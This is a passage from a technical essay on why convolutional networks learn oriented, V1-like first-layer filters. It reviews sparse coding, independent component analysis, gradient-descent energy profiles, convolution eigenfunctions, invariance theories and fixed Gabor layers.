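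This penalty can distinguish between rotations of the coefficients, which pairwise correlations cannot. For example, with S = log(1 + a²) and σ = 1, coefficients of 2 and 0 have a total penalty of log 5, or 1.61. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives 1.41 and −1.41, which have the same sum of squares but a total penalty of 2 log 3, or 2.20. The penalty therefore favours patterns that leave most coefficients near zero.

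The coefficients and the patterns both have to be found, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. It starts with random patterns, takes a patch and adjusts the coefficients to minimise E while the patterns stay fixed. A coefficient grows if its pattern matches the patch. It shrinks if other active patterns already account for the same pixels, and the penalty pulls it towards zero.
2. It subtracts the reconstruction from the patch and changes each pattern in proportion to this remaining error multiplied by the pattern's coefficient. If a pixel comes out 0.2 too dark and the coefficient is 3, the pattern becomes brighter there in proportion to 0.6. The algorithm averages these changes over 100 patches before applying them.
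3. It rescales the patterns so that all the coefficients keep the same variance.

The third step rescales the patterns, which could otherwise grow without limit because doubling every pattern and halving every coefficient gives the same reconstruction with a lower penalty. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Emergence of Complex-Like Cells in a Temporal Product Network*, used the absolute-value penalty and rescaled each pattern to length 1 for the same reason.

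Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16 by 16 patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They first filtered the photographs to flatten the spectrum and remove the finest detail. The patterns stopped changing after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. All but a few broad ones were local, oriented and limited to a band of spatial frequencies. Together the patterns covered the patch at several scales.

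The patterns matched V1 fairly well but not exactly. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. They were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

Experiments with artificial images are better evidence for the statistical explanation. When Olshausen and Field trained their algorithm on images made from a few active pixels, it learned single pixels. It learned gratings that filled the patch when the images were made from sparse gratings, and Gabor functions when they were made from sparse Gabor functions. The objective therefore has no built-in preference for edges, and the edges it learns from photographs come from structure in those images.

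Strictly, these patterns are parts for rebuilding a patch, while a first-layer filter measures a patch. To check the difference, Olshausen and Field presented single bright pixels and recorded how each coefficient responded. The resulting receptive fields looked much like the patterns. Gregor and LeCun trained a second set of weights to estimate the coefficients directly from the pixels, using a weighted sum and a nonlinear step, as in an ordinary network layer. These weights also became oriented edge detectors, and frames from a feature film gave much the same result as photographs.

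### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski obtained similar filters by requiring the outputs to be statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Independence is a stricter requirement than zero correlation. If u₁ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and u₂ = u₁², their covariance is zero, yet u₁ determines u₂. The two requirements are the same only for Gaussian data, and then every rotation of the whitened outputs is equally independent.

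Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm, a form of independent component analysis (ICA), passes each filter output u through an S-shaped function, y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). It then changes the filters to increase the joint entropy of all the y values, which is high when each output uses its whole range and no two outputs carry the same information. They trained the filters on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. They whitened the patches first, so the algorithm mostly had to find the right rotation.

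They measured sparseness by excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of an output's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian output and well above 0 for an output that is usually near zero but occasionally very large.

| Method | Filters | Mean excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Waves across the whole patch | 3.74 |
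| Symmetric whitening | Centre-surround, one-pixel centre | 4.5 |
| ICA | Local, mostly oriented | 10.04 |

Most of the ICA filters were very fine, whereas Olshausen and Field's patterns covered a broad range of scales. Part of the difference came from how each team prepared its photographs, since ICA also gave Gabor-like patterns at several scales when applied to Olshausen's filtered images. The choice of images and preprocessing therefore affects the details, even if edges appear either way. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* also cites a comparison by Ringach that found important differences between ICA components and macaque simple cells.

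### How much edges help

If edge filters exist because they remove redundancy, they should remove much more of it than other whitening filters do. Eichhorn and colleagues measured the difference on about 40,000 patches of natural scenes. A randomly rotated whitening removed 4.07 bits of redundancy per output from colour patches, and ICA, which produces edge filters, removed only 0.13 bits more. ICA's contribution was 3.20 per cent of the total for colour and 2.39 per cent for greyscale, and larger patches did not raise it much above 3 per cent.

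This seems to conflict with the large rise in kurtosis that Bell and Sejnowski found. But kurtosis depends heavily on rare, extreme outputs, and Eichhorn and colleagues warn that redundancy estimates based on it easily come out too high.

They also fitted a model in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its overall contrast. Rotating the filters does not change this model, so edge-shaped filters give it no advantage. It still described the data better than ICA did, with a code length of 1.65 bits per output for greyscale patches compared with 1.85 for ICA, even though it had only two adjustable parameters after whitening.

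Edge filters are still the best solution ICA finds, but they are only slightly better than the alternatives, so reducing redundancy is a weak explanation for why a brain or a network would develop them. Compression is an even weaker explanation for V1, which has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres. The comparison covered only linear filters, so edges could still help later, nonlinear stages more than these figures suggest.

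### The main axes of colour

Pairwise statistics explain more about colour. Red, green and blue values at the same pixel are strongly correlated, because a brighter surface usually raises all three. Eichhorn and colleagues describe earlier work by Buchsbaum and Gottschalk, and later by Ruderman and colleagues, in which principal component analysis of natural colours gave roughly a light-dark axis, a blue-yellow axis and a red-green axis.

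A made-up example shows where such axes come from. Suppose red, green and blue each have variance 1, red and green have a correlation of 0.9, and blue has a correlation of 0.8 with each of them. The principal components are then:

| Weights for red, green, blue | Contrast | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.96 | Light-dark | 89% |
| 1, 1, −2.08 | Yellow-blue | 8% |
| 1, −1, 0 | Red-green | 3% |

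The red-green contrast varies least because red and green are the most similar pair.

These axes help explain which colours a filter contrasts. Grey stripes and edges lie along the light-dark axis, while red-green and blue-yellow blobs and edges lie along the other two. Brightness and colour contrasts are uncorrelated along these axes, which may be partly why AlexNet's grey and coloured filters separate so readily.

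The axes don't explain the filters' shapes. In Eichhorn and colleagues' colour patches, both principal component analysis and ICA gave patterns with opposing colours, but only ICA's were local and oriented. The exact hues are also less certain than the axes suggest, because a whitened colour signal, like a whitened patch, stays white under any rotation.

### How training can produce local filters

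Sparse coding and ICA directly reward sparse or independent outputs. Training on labels does not, so a separate explanation is needed for how it could produce similar filters. A convolutional filter's small window also forces some localisation. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, removed this constraint by using a network in which every first-layer unit received the whole image.

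They made artificial 28 by 28 images by generating smooth Gaussian noise and passing each pixel through a function that levels off at high and low values. The images had patches of light and dark with fairly sharp borders. The network was trained to distinguish images with small patches from images with large ones, and it was right more than 98 per cent of the time. About half of its 100 first-layer units had weights concentrated in one small region, and the rest had wave-like weights across the image.

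Ingrosso and Goldt then replaced the images with Gaussian noise that had the same pairwise correlations. The network did only slightly worse, but none of its units became local. The task and network also stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the cause well.

To find the mechanism, they simplified the network to one unit and split the average change in its weights into two parts. One depends on pairwise correlations. The other depends on the fourth-order cumulant, which for pixels i, j, k and l is

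⟨xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ⟩ − CᵢⱼCₖₗ − CᵢₖCⱼₗ − CᵢₗCⱼₖ

The brackets ⟨ ⟩ denote an average over images, and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of two pixels, which have mean zero. The cumulant is what remains of the four-pixel average after subtracting the part that can be predicted from pairs of pixels, and it is zero for Gaussian images. The unit's weights became local only when the cumulant was included. In the full network, early learning followed pairwise statistics alone, and the weights became local later.

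Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out which non-Gaussian images have this effect. For one rectified unit and a similar task, they found that whether the weights become local depends largely on the excess kurtosis of individual pixels, which must be sufficiently negative; if it is sufficiently positive, the weights do not become local. The lowest possible value is −2, for pixels that are always either −1 or +1. With such pixels, the part of the update that shapes the weights grows more than proportionally with its input, so a region that starts slightly ahead pulls further ahead until it dominates. For such data, their equations correctly predicted the position of the final peak in 26 of 28 runs.

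Non-Gaussian images are therefore not enough to produce local filters. Lufkin and colleagues proved, under a mild condition on the correlations, that a unit trained on elliptical data develops waves instead of local weights. Elliptical distributions include the Gaussian and others with very long tails. The contrast model that closely fitted Eichhorn and colleagues' patches is also elliptical. If natural images followed it exactly, this mechanism would not produce local filters and ICA would have no preferred rotation. Any such preference must come from how real images depart from that model.

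The theory also differs from sparse coding. ICA found local patterns in artificial data whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of +7.66, whereas the theory predicts that the trained unit would not find them. Learning from labels and learning a sparse code can therefore lead to similar filters for different reasons.

So far the theory explains localisation but not orientation. Lufkin and colleagues found no preference for orientation or phase in their units, and they tested artificial data instead of photographs. They suggest that adding noise to the model might help, because an earlier model of efficient coding linked noise to orientation.

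### Learning filters without labels

If image statistics determine the filters, different learning methods should learn similar filters from the same kind of photographs. In *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis*, Grinberg, Hopfield and Krotov (2019) trained filters with a rule that uses neither labels nor the network's errors. For each image patch, the rule ranks the filters by their output. It moves the top-ranked filter towards the patch, moves one lower-ranked filter slightly away and leaves the rest unchanged.

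On CIFAR-10, most of the resulting filters were black and white and responded to oriented edges, corners, the ends of bars, spots or more complicated shapes. Others responded to colour and tended to be less selective for orientation. Filters trained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels looked similar.

Grinberg and colleagues then fixed these filters and trained only a classifier on top, and compared the result with networks of similar size that learned every layer from labels:

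| Test | First layer learned without labels | All layers learned from labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one filter size, errors | 27.80% | 27.11% |
| CIFAR-10, several filter sizes, errors | 23.40% | 22.57% |
| Small ImageNet images, first guess wrong | 84.13% | 79.72% |

The fixed filters were nearly as good on CIFAR-10 but clearly worse on ImageNet. The networks with fixed filters also normalised each patch and used a much steeper nonlinearity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the filters were learned. Still, image statistics alone were enough to produce a useful first layer for these shallow networks.

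However, Grinberg and colleagues displayed the filters beside the first layers of two standard networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, and described the two sets as very different. They cautioned that these networks are much deeper and were trained on full-size photographs. The display may also exaggerate the difference, since it shows both zero and negative weights as black, which hides the dark flanks of a Gabor-like filter.

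The learning rule probably matters too. It moves each filter towards whole patches of unwhitened pixels, so the filter comes to resemble a typical patch. Olshausen and Field, and Bell and Sejnowski, instead whitened their images and looked for sparse or independent components. Natural images can therefore supply the edges and colour contrasts without determining the filters' form.

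## Do convolution and gradient descent explain the filters?

If photographs do not fully determine the form of the filters, the network's design or its training procedure might. Two such explanations do not require the filters to be useful for recognition. Chowers and Weiss base theirs on gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the network's error. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (Hadji and Wildes, 2020) bases its explanation on convolution.

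### The energy profile

Chowers and Weiss measure how strongly a whole first layer responds to each of the main patterns in its input. They cut the training images into patches the size of the filters and find the principal components of these patches, u₁, u₂ and so on. For natural images, the components are close to waves, ranging from broad to fine. If the layer has K filters, its sensitivity to component i is

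eᵢ = √[(1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²]

where wₖ is the k-th filter. The list of these sensitivities is the layer's energy profile. For 3 by 3 colour filters it has 27 entries, one for each weight in a filter.

The profile is roughly flat before training and peaks at intermediate frequencies afterwards, with low values for very broad and very fine patterns. The peak appears regardless of the random starting weights, and in quite different networks. The table gives correlations between profiles for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and CelebA (photographs of faces). VGG-11 is a shallower version of the VGG-19 network that predicted V1 responses.

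| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 with different starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG-11 with different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG-11 trained on true and on random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG-11 before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The last row is weaker evidence of change than it seems, because an almost flat profile contains little except random bumps and would correlate poorly with nearly anything. The change from a flat profile to a peaked one is stronger evidence.

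### Random filters and random labels

The middle band might exist because it helps recognition. Fine detail is often noisy, and broad differences in brightness often come from the lighting instead of the object. Chowers and Weiss tested this by leaving the first layer of several VGG networks at its random starting weights and training only the later layers on CIFAR-10. In the deeper networks, accuracy was almost the same as when they trained every layer. The later layers evidently compensated for the random filters.

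This result may depend on the size of the filters. VGG's first layer has 64 filters, and a 3 by 3 colour patch can vary in only 27 independent directions, so 64 random filters almost certainly measure all of them. AlexNet's 96 filters can measure at most 96 of the 363 directions in an 11 by 11 colour patch. With 96 random filters of that size, the layer would lose information, and a poor choice of directions could reduce accuracy. The experiment did not include filters that large.

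A network can memorise a training set in which each image's label is random, but no frequency band is better than another for recognising the classes, because the images in each class have nothing in common. In the random-label experiment, the profiles still correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from true labels, so usefulness for recognising objects cannot be the main reason for the band.

### Why training favours a middle band

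To find the reason, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network with one layer of filters and no rectifier. Its output is the sum of the filters' average responses over the image. Gradient descent adjusts the filters to reduce the squared difference between this output and the label.

The principal components can be treated one at a time. Let λ be the typical amplitude of a component in the patches (its root-mean-square value), and let a be the average filter's weight on that component. Let β be the average product of the component and the label. Leaving out constant factors, which do not affect the comparison between components, one training step with step size η replaces a with

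a − η(λ²a − β)

If a starts at zero, its value after t steps is

a = (β/λ²) · [1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ]

The theory assumes that labels are uncorrelated with individual components. This is true by construction for random labels, and Chowers and Weiss measured correlations close to zero for the true labels of CIFAR-10 and of ten ImageNet classes. With unlimited data β would then be zero and the filters would learn nothing. A finite training set always contains small chance correlations, however, and their typical size is proportional to λ, because doubling a component's amplitude doubles its product with the label. Replacing β with a multiple of λ gives

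sensitivity ∝ [1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ] / λ

The labels have dropped out of the formula. Only the image statistics, the step size and the length of training remain.

Take a step size of 0.01 and three components with amplitudes 5, 1 and 0.2. In natural images, these would be a broad pattern, a medium one and a fine one. Their relative sensitivities are:

| Training steps | Amplitude 5 (broad) | Amplitude 1 (medium) | Amplitude 0.2 (fine) |
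|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The weight on a strong component grows quickly but stops at a small value, because a small weight on a strong signal is enough to produce the required output. The weight on a weak component must eventually become large but grows slowly. After 100 steps, the weight on the broad pattern has stopped growing and the weight on the fine one has hardly changed, so sensitivity is greatest for the medium one. This peak is in the middle band because training stopped early. With more training it moves towards finer patterns, and in the limit sensitivity is proportional to 1/λ, which is whitening.

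Chowers and Weiss then compared the formula with real networks, which have many layers and rectifiers. Its correlation with the measured profiles was 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 for five ImageNet networks. They chose the value of t that fitted each profile best, so t is an adjustable parameter, not the number of steps the network took. One parameter cannot produce arbitrary curves, though, and the formula's correlation with untrained layers was only about 0.1.

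Real first layers also partially whiten their input, as the theory predicts. The correlation between outputs ten pixels apart was about 0.2 for trained filters. For random filters it was above 0.5, about the same as for the original pixels.

Chowers and Weiss also changed the supposed causes in two further experiments. In one, they multiplied a single component by a constant in every patch. The new profile matched the formula once they made the same change to the component's amplitude in the formula. In the other, they sorted the CIFAR-10 images by their energy in one component and used the ten resulting groups as classes. For the 15th component, the correlation between the profiles from these labels and from random labels fell to around zero. Labels can therefore affect the first layer when they depend strongly on a particular pattern, but ordinary object labels do not depend on any one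 pattern strongly enough to do this.

The theory also doesn't explain the relabelling result. A component that is positive as often as negative is uncorrelated with a label that depends on its square, so the simplified network would hardly respond to such labels. The real network did respond to them, presumably because its rectifiers let it measure energy.

The derivation also assumes that different patches of the same image are uncorrelated, which is not true of photographs. The formula's success in real networks suggests that this error matters little for the profile, but the proof does not explain why.

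### Filters with the same profile can look different

The energy profile cannot distinguish Gabor filters from scrambled mixtures of them. Suppose a layer has two filters, whose responses to some wave are 3 and 4. The squares sum to 25. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees replaces the filters with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The responses become 4.95 and −0.71, and their squares still sum to 25. The same is true for every wave and any number of filters, so the profile does not change even if the mixing destroys every recognisable stripe.

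This helps when comparing networks, because two layers can carry the same information in differently mixed filters. But it also means that a correlation of 0.99 between profiles isn't evidence that the filters have the same shapes.

The simplified network would not produce a varied set of shapes anyway. Gradient descent changes all its filters by the same amount at each step, so if the starting weights are very small, the filters end up as near copies of one pattern. The formula gives the strength of each wave in that pattern, but chance correlations with the labels determine whether each wave is positive or negative. The pattern would usually look like noise restricted to a band of frequencies, because the waves would have to line up at one place to form an edge.

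The formula is more useful for colour, where it could help explain why a first layer responds so strongly. In the made-up colour example from the previous section, the light-dark axis accounted for 89 per cent of the variance and the red-green axis for 3 per cent. Full whitening would make a layer about five times as sensitive to a red-green contrast as to a light-dark contrast of the same size. The formula does not explain why colour and brightness end up in separate filters, because mixing the filters would leave the profile unchanged.

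### Waves as eigenfunctions of convolution

Hadji and Wildes try to explain the shape that the energy profile does not capture. They start from the fact that convolving a sine wave with any filter gives a sine wave of the same frequency, in which only the strength and position can differ.

SIFT's derivative filter, −1, 0, +1, shows this. For the input sin(ux), its output at position x is

sin(u(x + 1)) − sin(u(x − 1)) = 2 sin(u) · cos(ux)

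The output has the same frequency as the input but is shifted by a quarter of a cycle. For a wave that repeats every 12 pixels, 2 sin(u) is 1, so the strength does not change. For one that repeats every 4 pixels, the strength doubles.

A complex exponential, eⁱᵘˣ = cos(ux) + i sin(ux), combines the two phases and makes the rule simpler. For any filter h,

Σₐ h(a) · eⁱᵘ⁽ˣ⁺ᵃ⁾ = eⁱᵘˣ · Σₐ h(a) · eⁱᵘᵃ

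The sum on the right does not depend on x, so the filter multiplies the input by one complex number. If an operation only multiplies a function by a number, that function is called an eigenfunction of the operation. Complex exponentials are therefore the eigenfunctions of convolution.

These waves extend across the whole image, whereas a network's filters are small. Hadji and Wildes make the waves local by multiplying them by a window that is highest at its centre:

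w(x) · eⁱᵘˣ = w(x) · [cos(ux) + i sin(ux)]

If the window is Gaussian, the two parts are Gabor functions with phases 90 degrees apart. In two dimensions, u has a direction as well as a size, so the stripes have an orientation. Each part is therefore an oriented bandpass filter that responds best to frequencies near u, with a bandwidth inversely proportional to the width of the window.

Hadji and Wildes conclude that convolutional networks learn such filters because of their architecture, regardless of the images or learning algorithm. They argue that training improves a network by letting its filters span as much of the input as possible, and that windowed waves are the natural way to do this locally.

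The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Waves are eigenfunctions of convolution with any filter h, including random noise or a single bright pixel, so this property does not constrain the filter's weights.

Filters do not have to be waves to span the input either. Nine filters that each copy one pixel span every possible 3 by 3 grey patch, and nine random filters almost certainly do too. The frozen VGG layers show that a deep network can work well with such filters. The window is also an extra assumption, because nothing in the architecture makes a filter's weights fade towards its edges.

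Convolution alone is not enough to make first-layer filters become Gabor functions. In Springenberg and colleagues' ImageNet network, the first layer was an ordinary convolution with 11 by 11 filters, yet the usual Gabor patterns appeared only in the third layer.

### Gabor fits at every layer

If the argument is right, every convolutional layer should have oriented bandpass filters, not just the first. To test this, Hadji and Wildes fitted a Gabor-like function to the filters of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG16, adjusting the function's frequency, orientation and envelope width. They then measured the root-mean-square difference between each filter and its fit.

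In AlexNet's first layer, the median error was below 0.04 and 95 per cent of errors were below 0.15. The median was below 0.02 in every later layer. First-layer errors were larger in the other networks, especially VGG16, but their later-layer errors were similar to AlexNet's. The largest errors were for filters that were nearly flat or had no visible structure.

To judge whether an error of 0.04 is small, Hadji and Wildes added noise to an ideal Gabor-like filter. Noise of about 6 per cent of the range of the filter's values produced the same error, which they took as a sign that the fits were close.

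That comparison is fair only if the learned filters' weights are about as large as the ideal filter's. Krizhevsky and colleagues started AlexNet's weights as random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Predicting zero for every weight would fit that noise with an error of about 0.01, lower than a median just below 0.02. Hadji and Wildes do not describe any rescaling that would prevent this problem. The drop in error after the first layer could therefore partly reflect smaller weights instead of filters that are closer to Gabor functions. Bertoni and colleagues' correlations provide the share of variance explained, which does not depend on the size of the weights.

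Many later layers in these networks also use 3 by 3 filters, which are too small for a close fit to reveal much. Even a linear formula with three adjustable numbers explains a third of the variance of nine random weights on average. Comparing these fits with fits to untrained filters would show how much of the agreement comes from training, but the study does not do this.

The prediction also cannot apply to 1 by 1 filters, which have no spatial pattern and are used in most of ResNet-50's convolutional layers.

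### Oriented cells from random noise

Hadji and Wildes also point to a network that developed oriented filters without images or any other input from an environment. Linsker (1986), in a series of three papers titled *From basic network principles to neural architecture*, simulated layers of cells with local, initially random connections that developed one layer at a time. The connections followed a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the two cells it joins tend to be active together. The second paper reports that cells similar to Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells emerged in this network, although Linsker had not specified any preferred orientation.

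The input was random, but the signals reaching the later layers were not. Davey, Grayden and Burkitt (2022), in *Emergence of radial orientation selectivity*, analysed a three-layer version. Cells in the first layer fire independently. Each second-layer cell adds up signals from a neighbourhood of first-layer cells, so two nearby cells share many inputs and tend to fire together. Their correlation falls with the distance d between them as

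exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ is the radius of the neighbourhood. At a distance of σ the correlation is 0.61, and at 2σ it is 0.14. The third layer therefore receives smooth, correlated patterns that come entirely from the wiring.

A Hebbian rule amplifies whichever pattern varies most. For the two correlated pixels from the previous section, the scaled sum has a variance of 1.8 and the difference has a variance of 0.2. If each learning step adds a tenth of the variance times the current weight, the weight on the sum grows by 18% per step and the weight on the difference by 2%. After 50 steps, the weight on the sum has grown almost 4,000-fold and the weight on the difference less than threefold. In Linsker's network, upper and lower limits on each connection stop this growth. Two constants in the learning rule also control the average strength of a cell's connections, and changing them can change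 which pattern dominates.

With suitable constants, the third layer develops centre-surround cells. Orientation selectivity requires more layers or other changes to the model. Linsker obtained it in later layers, and Wimbauer and colleagues obtained it in the third layer by adding inhibitory connections between neighbouring cells. Davey and colleagues showed that it can also arise if the density of cells in the first layer changes with distance from the centre. In that case, the preferred orientations tend to point towards the centre, as they do in real visual cortex.

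These results show that oriented cells can form without photographs, and they could help explain how orientation selectivity develops in animals before their eyes open. But they do not show that a convolutional network trained on noise would learn Gabor filters in its first layer. That layer receives the pixels directly, with no earlier wiring to correlate them. In white-noise images every component has the same amplitude, so Chowers and Weiss's formula predicts a flat profile with no preferred band.

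### Moving images seen through a small window

A third kind of theory relates the filters to image changes that leave an object's identity the same. In *The computational magic of the ventral stream*, Poggio, Mutch and colleagues (2012) propose that the visual cortex learns how images transform so that it can discount those changes later. A V1 cell responds to only a small part of the image, where almost any smooth motion looks like a shift over a short time, so shifts are effectively all the cell can learn.

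Suppose that the window is a function g, highest at the centre. If r is the correlation between pixels as a function of their separation, the covariance of the cell's inputs at positions x and y is

g(x) · r(x − y) · g(y)

Poggio and colleagues assume that the cell learns by Oja's rule, a Hebbian rule with a term that stops the weights from growing without limit. It changes the weights w by

η · y(x − yw)

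where x now stands for the list of inputs, y is the cell's output and η is the step size. This rule converges to the leading eigenvector of the covariance. With a square window whose opposite edges join up, the eigenvectors are waves. With a Gaussian window, they are close to Gabor functions.

This theory supplies a step that Hadji and Wildes leave out. Its eigenvectors are those of the input covariance rather than of convolution in general, and the learning rule is known to converge to one of them. The theory derives the stripes, but it still assumes the window because it starts with a localised cell.

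Orientation comes from motion. If a picture of vertical stripes slides sideways, the brightness at each point changes, but not if it slides up or down. The retina responds partly to changes over time, so it responds more strongly to stripes that lie across the direction of motion. In the simulations, the leading eigenvectors for an image moving in one direction all had the same orientation.

Poggio and colleagues also ran the simulation with unrelated still images. The patterns were still Gabor-like, but different eigenvectors had perpendicular orientations and, in some cases, the wavelength was infinite, which means there were no stripes. With motion, the wavelength stayed finite and grew in proportion to the width of the envelope, as it does in data from cats, macaques and mice. This agreement is impressive because the simulation's filters used values measured in macaques and needed no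 further fitting. But the wavelength grew too slowly when they replaced one of the blurring steps with a Gaussian blur, so the agreement depends on the simulation's details.

Shifts alone do not reproduce the V1 data; the kind of image also matters. When Poggio and colleagues moved white noise past the window instead of photographs, the wavelength stayed almost constant at all window sizes.

The theory also predicts that the envelope is always longer along the stripes than across them, but Nguyen and colleagues later found many cells in cats with the opposite proportions.

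The theory has a more basic problem when applied to AlexNet. AlexNet learned by gradient descent from separate, labeled still photographs, so it had no direction of motion to orient its filters and no Hebbian rule to select a principal component.

### Filters that ignore shifts

In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) do not rely on a particular learning rule. They ask what a network's weights must look like if its output does not change under a group of transformations. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as all shifts of a row of pixels where a pixel pushed off one end returns at the other.

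A unit with the complex weights 1, i, −1, −i takes a row of four pixels and outputs the squared magnitude of their weighted sum. For the input 3, 1, 0, 0, the sum is 3 + i, so the output is 9 + 1 = 10. Shifting the input by one pixel gives 0, 3, 1, 0. The sum becomes −1 + 3i, and the output is still 10. A unit that squares its sum but has the real weights 1, 0, −1, 0 outputs 9 before the shift and 1 after it.

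The complex weights are equivalent to two real filters, 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, −1, which are a quarter of a cycle apart. Squaring their outputs and adding the squares is the usual model of a V1 complex cell.

Researchers already knew that waves have this property. Marchetti and colleagues proved the converse for certain kinds of network. In these networks, if the output is invariant to a group of transformations, each unit's weights must be one of the group's harmonics, up to a linear transformation. For shifts, the harmonics are waves, which have orientations in two dimensions. Other groups have other harmonics. When Sanborn and colleagues trained a network to produce output invariant to rotations, it learned patterns resembling waves that run around a circle. Changing the required invariance changed the filters, which is good evidence that invariance can shape them.

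The theorem also covers some deep networks, but only under conditions that ordinary networks do not meet. The first layer must have complex-valued weights, its units' weight vectors must be orthogonal to each other, and its nonlinearity must be smooth around zero. AlexNet has real-valued weights and uses a rectifier, which is not smooth at zero.

Marchetti and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory does not cover local filters such as Gabor functions. The theory's harmonics fill the whole image, and a wave that fades towards its edges is not an exact harmonic of any shift group. They suspect that groupoids, which are more general than groups, could handle local symmetries, but leave this for future work.

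Applying even an extended theorem would require showing that trained networks are invariant enough. Photographs do not wrap around at their edges, and recognition networks tolerate shifts only approximately. The random-label results are also hard to explain by learned invariance. Random labels do not train a network to ignore lighting or small changes in an object's shape, yet they produce nearly the same frequency band as real labels. The theory could still apply to shift tolerance, because convolution and pooling partly build it in regardless of the labels.

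### Band, orientation, localisation and colour

The accounts explain different properties of the filters, and some assume a property that others try to derive:

| Account | Frequency band | Orientation | Localisation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowers and Weiss | Explained by image statistics and limited training | Not explained | Set by the filter's size | Sensitivity partly explained |
| Hadji and Wildes | Any band possible | Follows if filters are waves | Assumed through the window | Not explained |
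| Linsker | Depends on the wiring | Possible under extra conditions | Comes from local wiring | Not explained |
| Poggio and colleagues | Explained for natural images | Explained by motion | Assumed through the window | Not explained |
| Marchetti and colleagues | Any band possible | Explained for exact invariance to shifts | Not explained | Not explained |

The filters' frequency band is their best-explained property, because Chowers and Weiss derived it from gradient descent, tested it in ordinary networks and varied its proposed causes. Localisation within a filter's window still seems to require the higher-order image statistics that Ingrosso and Goldt studied.

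The largest gap in the explanation is why the filters are oriented. Sparse coding and ICA produce oriented filters from still photographs, but networks trained on labels use neither method. The theories based on motion and invariance derive oriented waves, but under conditions that AlexNet does not meet.

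## What happens when the first layer is built to copy V1?

Researchers have many times replaced a network's first layer with a copy of V1, usually a bank of Gabor functions whose weights stay fixed while the later layers train. If ordinary training already produced V1's filters, this replacement would change almost nothing. The results support the claim that V1-like filters are good enough for recognition when trained layers follow them. These filters do better than learned ones mainly on images unlike the training images, and noise accounts for some of the best-known gains. Ordinary training produces filters that resemble V1's only in general appearance.

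### Recognising objects with Gabor filters

*Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (2008) tested V1-like filters without any deeper layers. The program converted each photograph to greyscale and resized it to 150 pixels on its longer side. At each pixel, it subtracted the average of the surrounding 3 by 3 window, then divided by the window's norm if that norm was greater than 1. This evened out the contrast without amplifying noise in faint areas such as a blank wall. The program then applied Gabor filters, with a threshold and an upper limit on their outputs.

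With a simple classifier on top, this system beat the leading recognition programs of the time on a standard benchmark of photographs. It did badly on a test in which the objects varied more in position, size and pose. V1-like filters alone were enough for the benchmark mostly because it was too easy.

Trained later layers can compensate for much of what a fixed first layer lacks, as in the networks with frozen random filters and the scattering hybrids, so a network should also work with fixed Gabor filters. Passi, Kazemian and Bonner (2024) argue in *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex* that spatial filters also do not need to be learned for predicting brain responses.

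A milder approach lets training adjust the filters but forces them to remain Gabor functions. Training then adjusts the function's five shape parameters instead of each weight separately. Gradient descent can do this because the chain rule converts the error at each weight into an error for each parameter. For the phase φ,

∂E/∂φ = Σ (∂E/∂w) · (∂w/∂φ)

∂w/∂φ = −exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · sin(2πu/λ + φ)

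where E is the network's error and the sum runs over all the filter's weights. A training step can slide the stripes sideways, but it cannot change one pixel of the filter independently of the others.

*GaborNet* (2019) reports that networks constrained in this way outperformed ordinary ones on several datasets. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) reports that their accuracy was usually close to that of standard networks and sometimes better, and that they were more resistant to disturbances to the image. Gabor layers can therefore replace free filters with little loss of accuracy when their parameters are learned during training.

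Fixing the filters completely tends to reduce performance more. In *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021) acknowledge that networks with fixed early filters had not yet matched the best fully trained networks on standard benchmarks. The argument for fixing the filters depends on how networks perform on other tests.

### From photographs to sketches

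Kang, Baek and Paik (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Prewired static visual receptive fields for environment-agnostic perception*. They replaced AlexNet's first layer with Gabor filters of various orientations, spatial frequencies and envelopes, and kept these fixed during training. They used PACS, a dataset of seven object classes, such as dogs and elephants, in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained the network on one style and tested it on the same classes in another.

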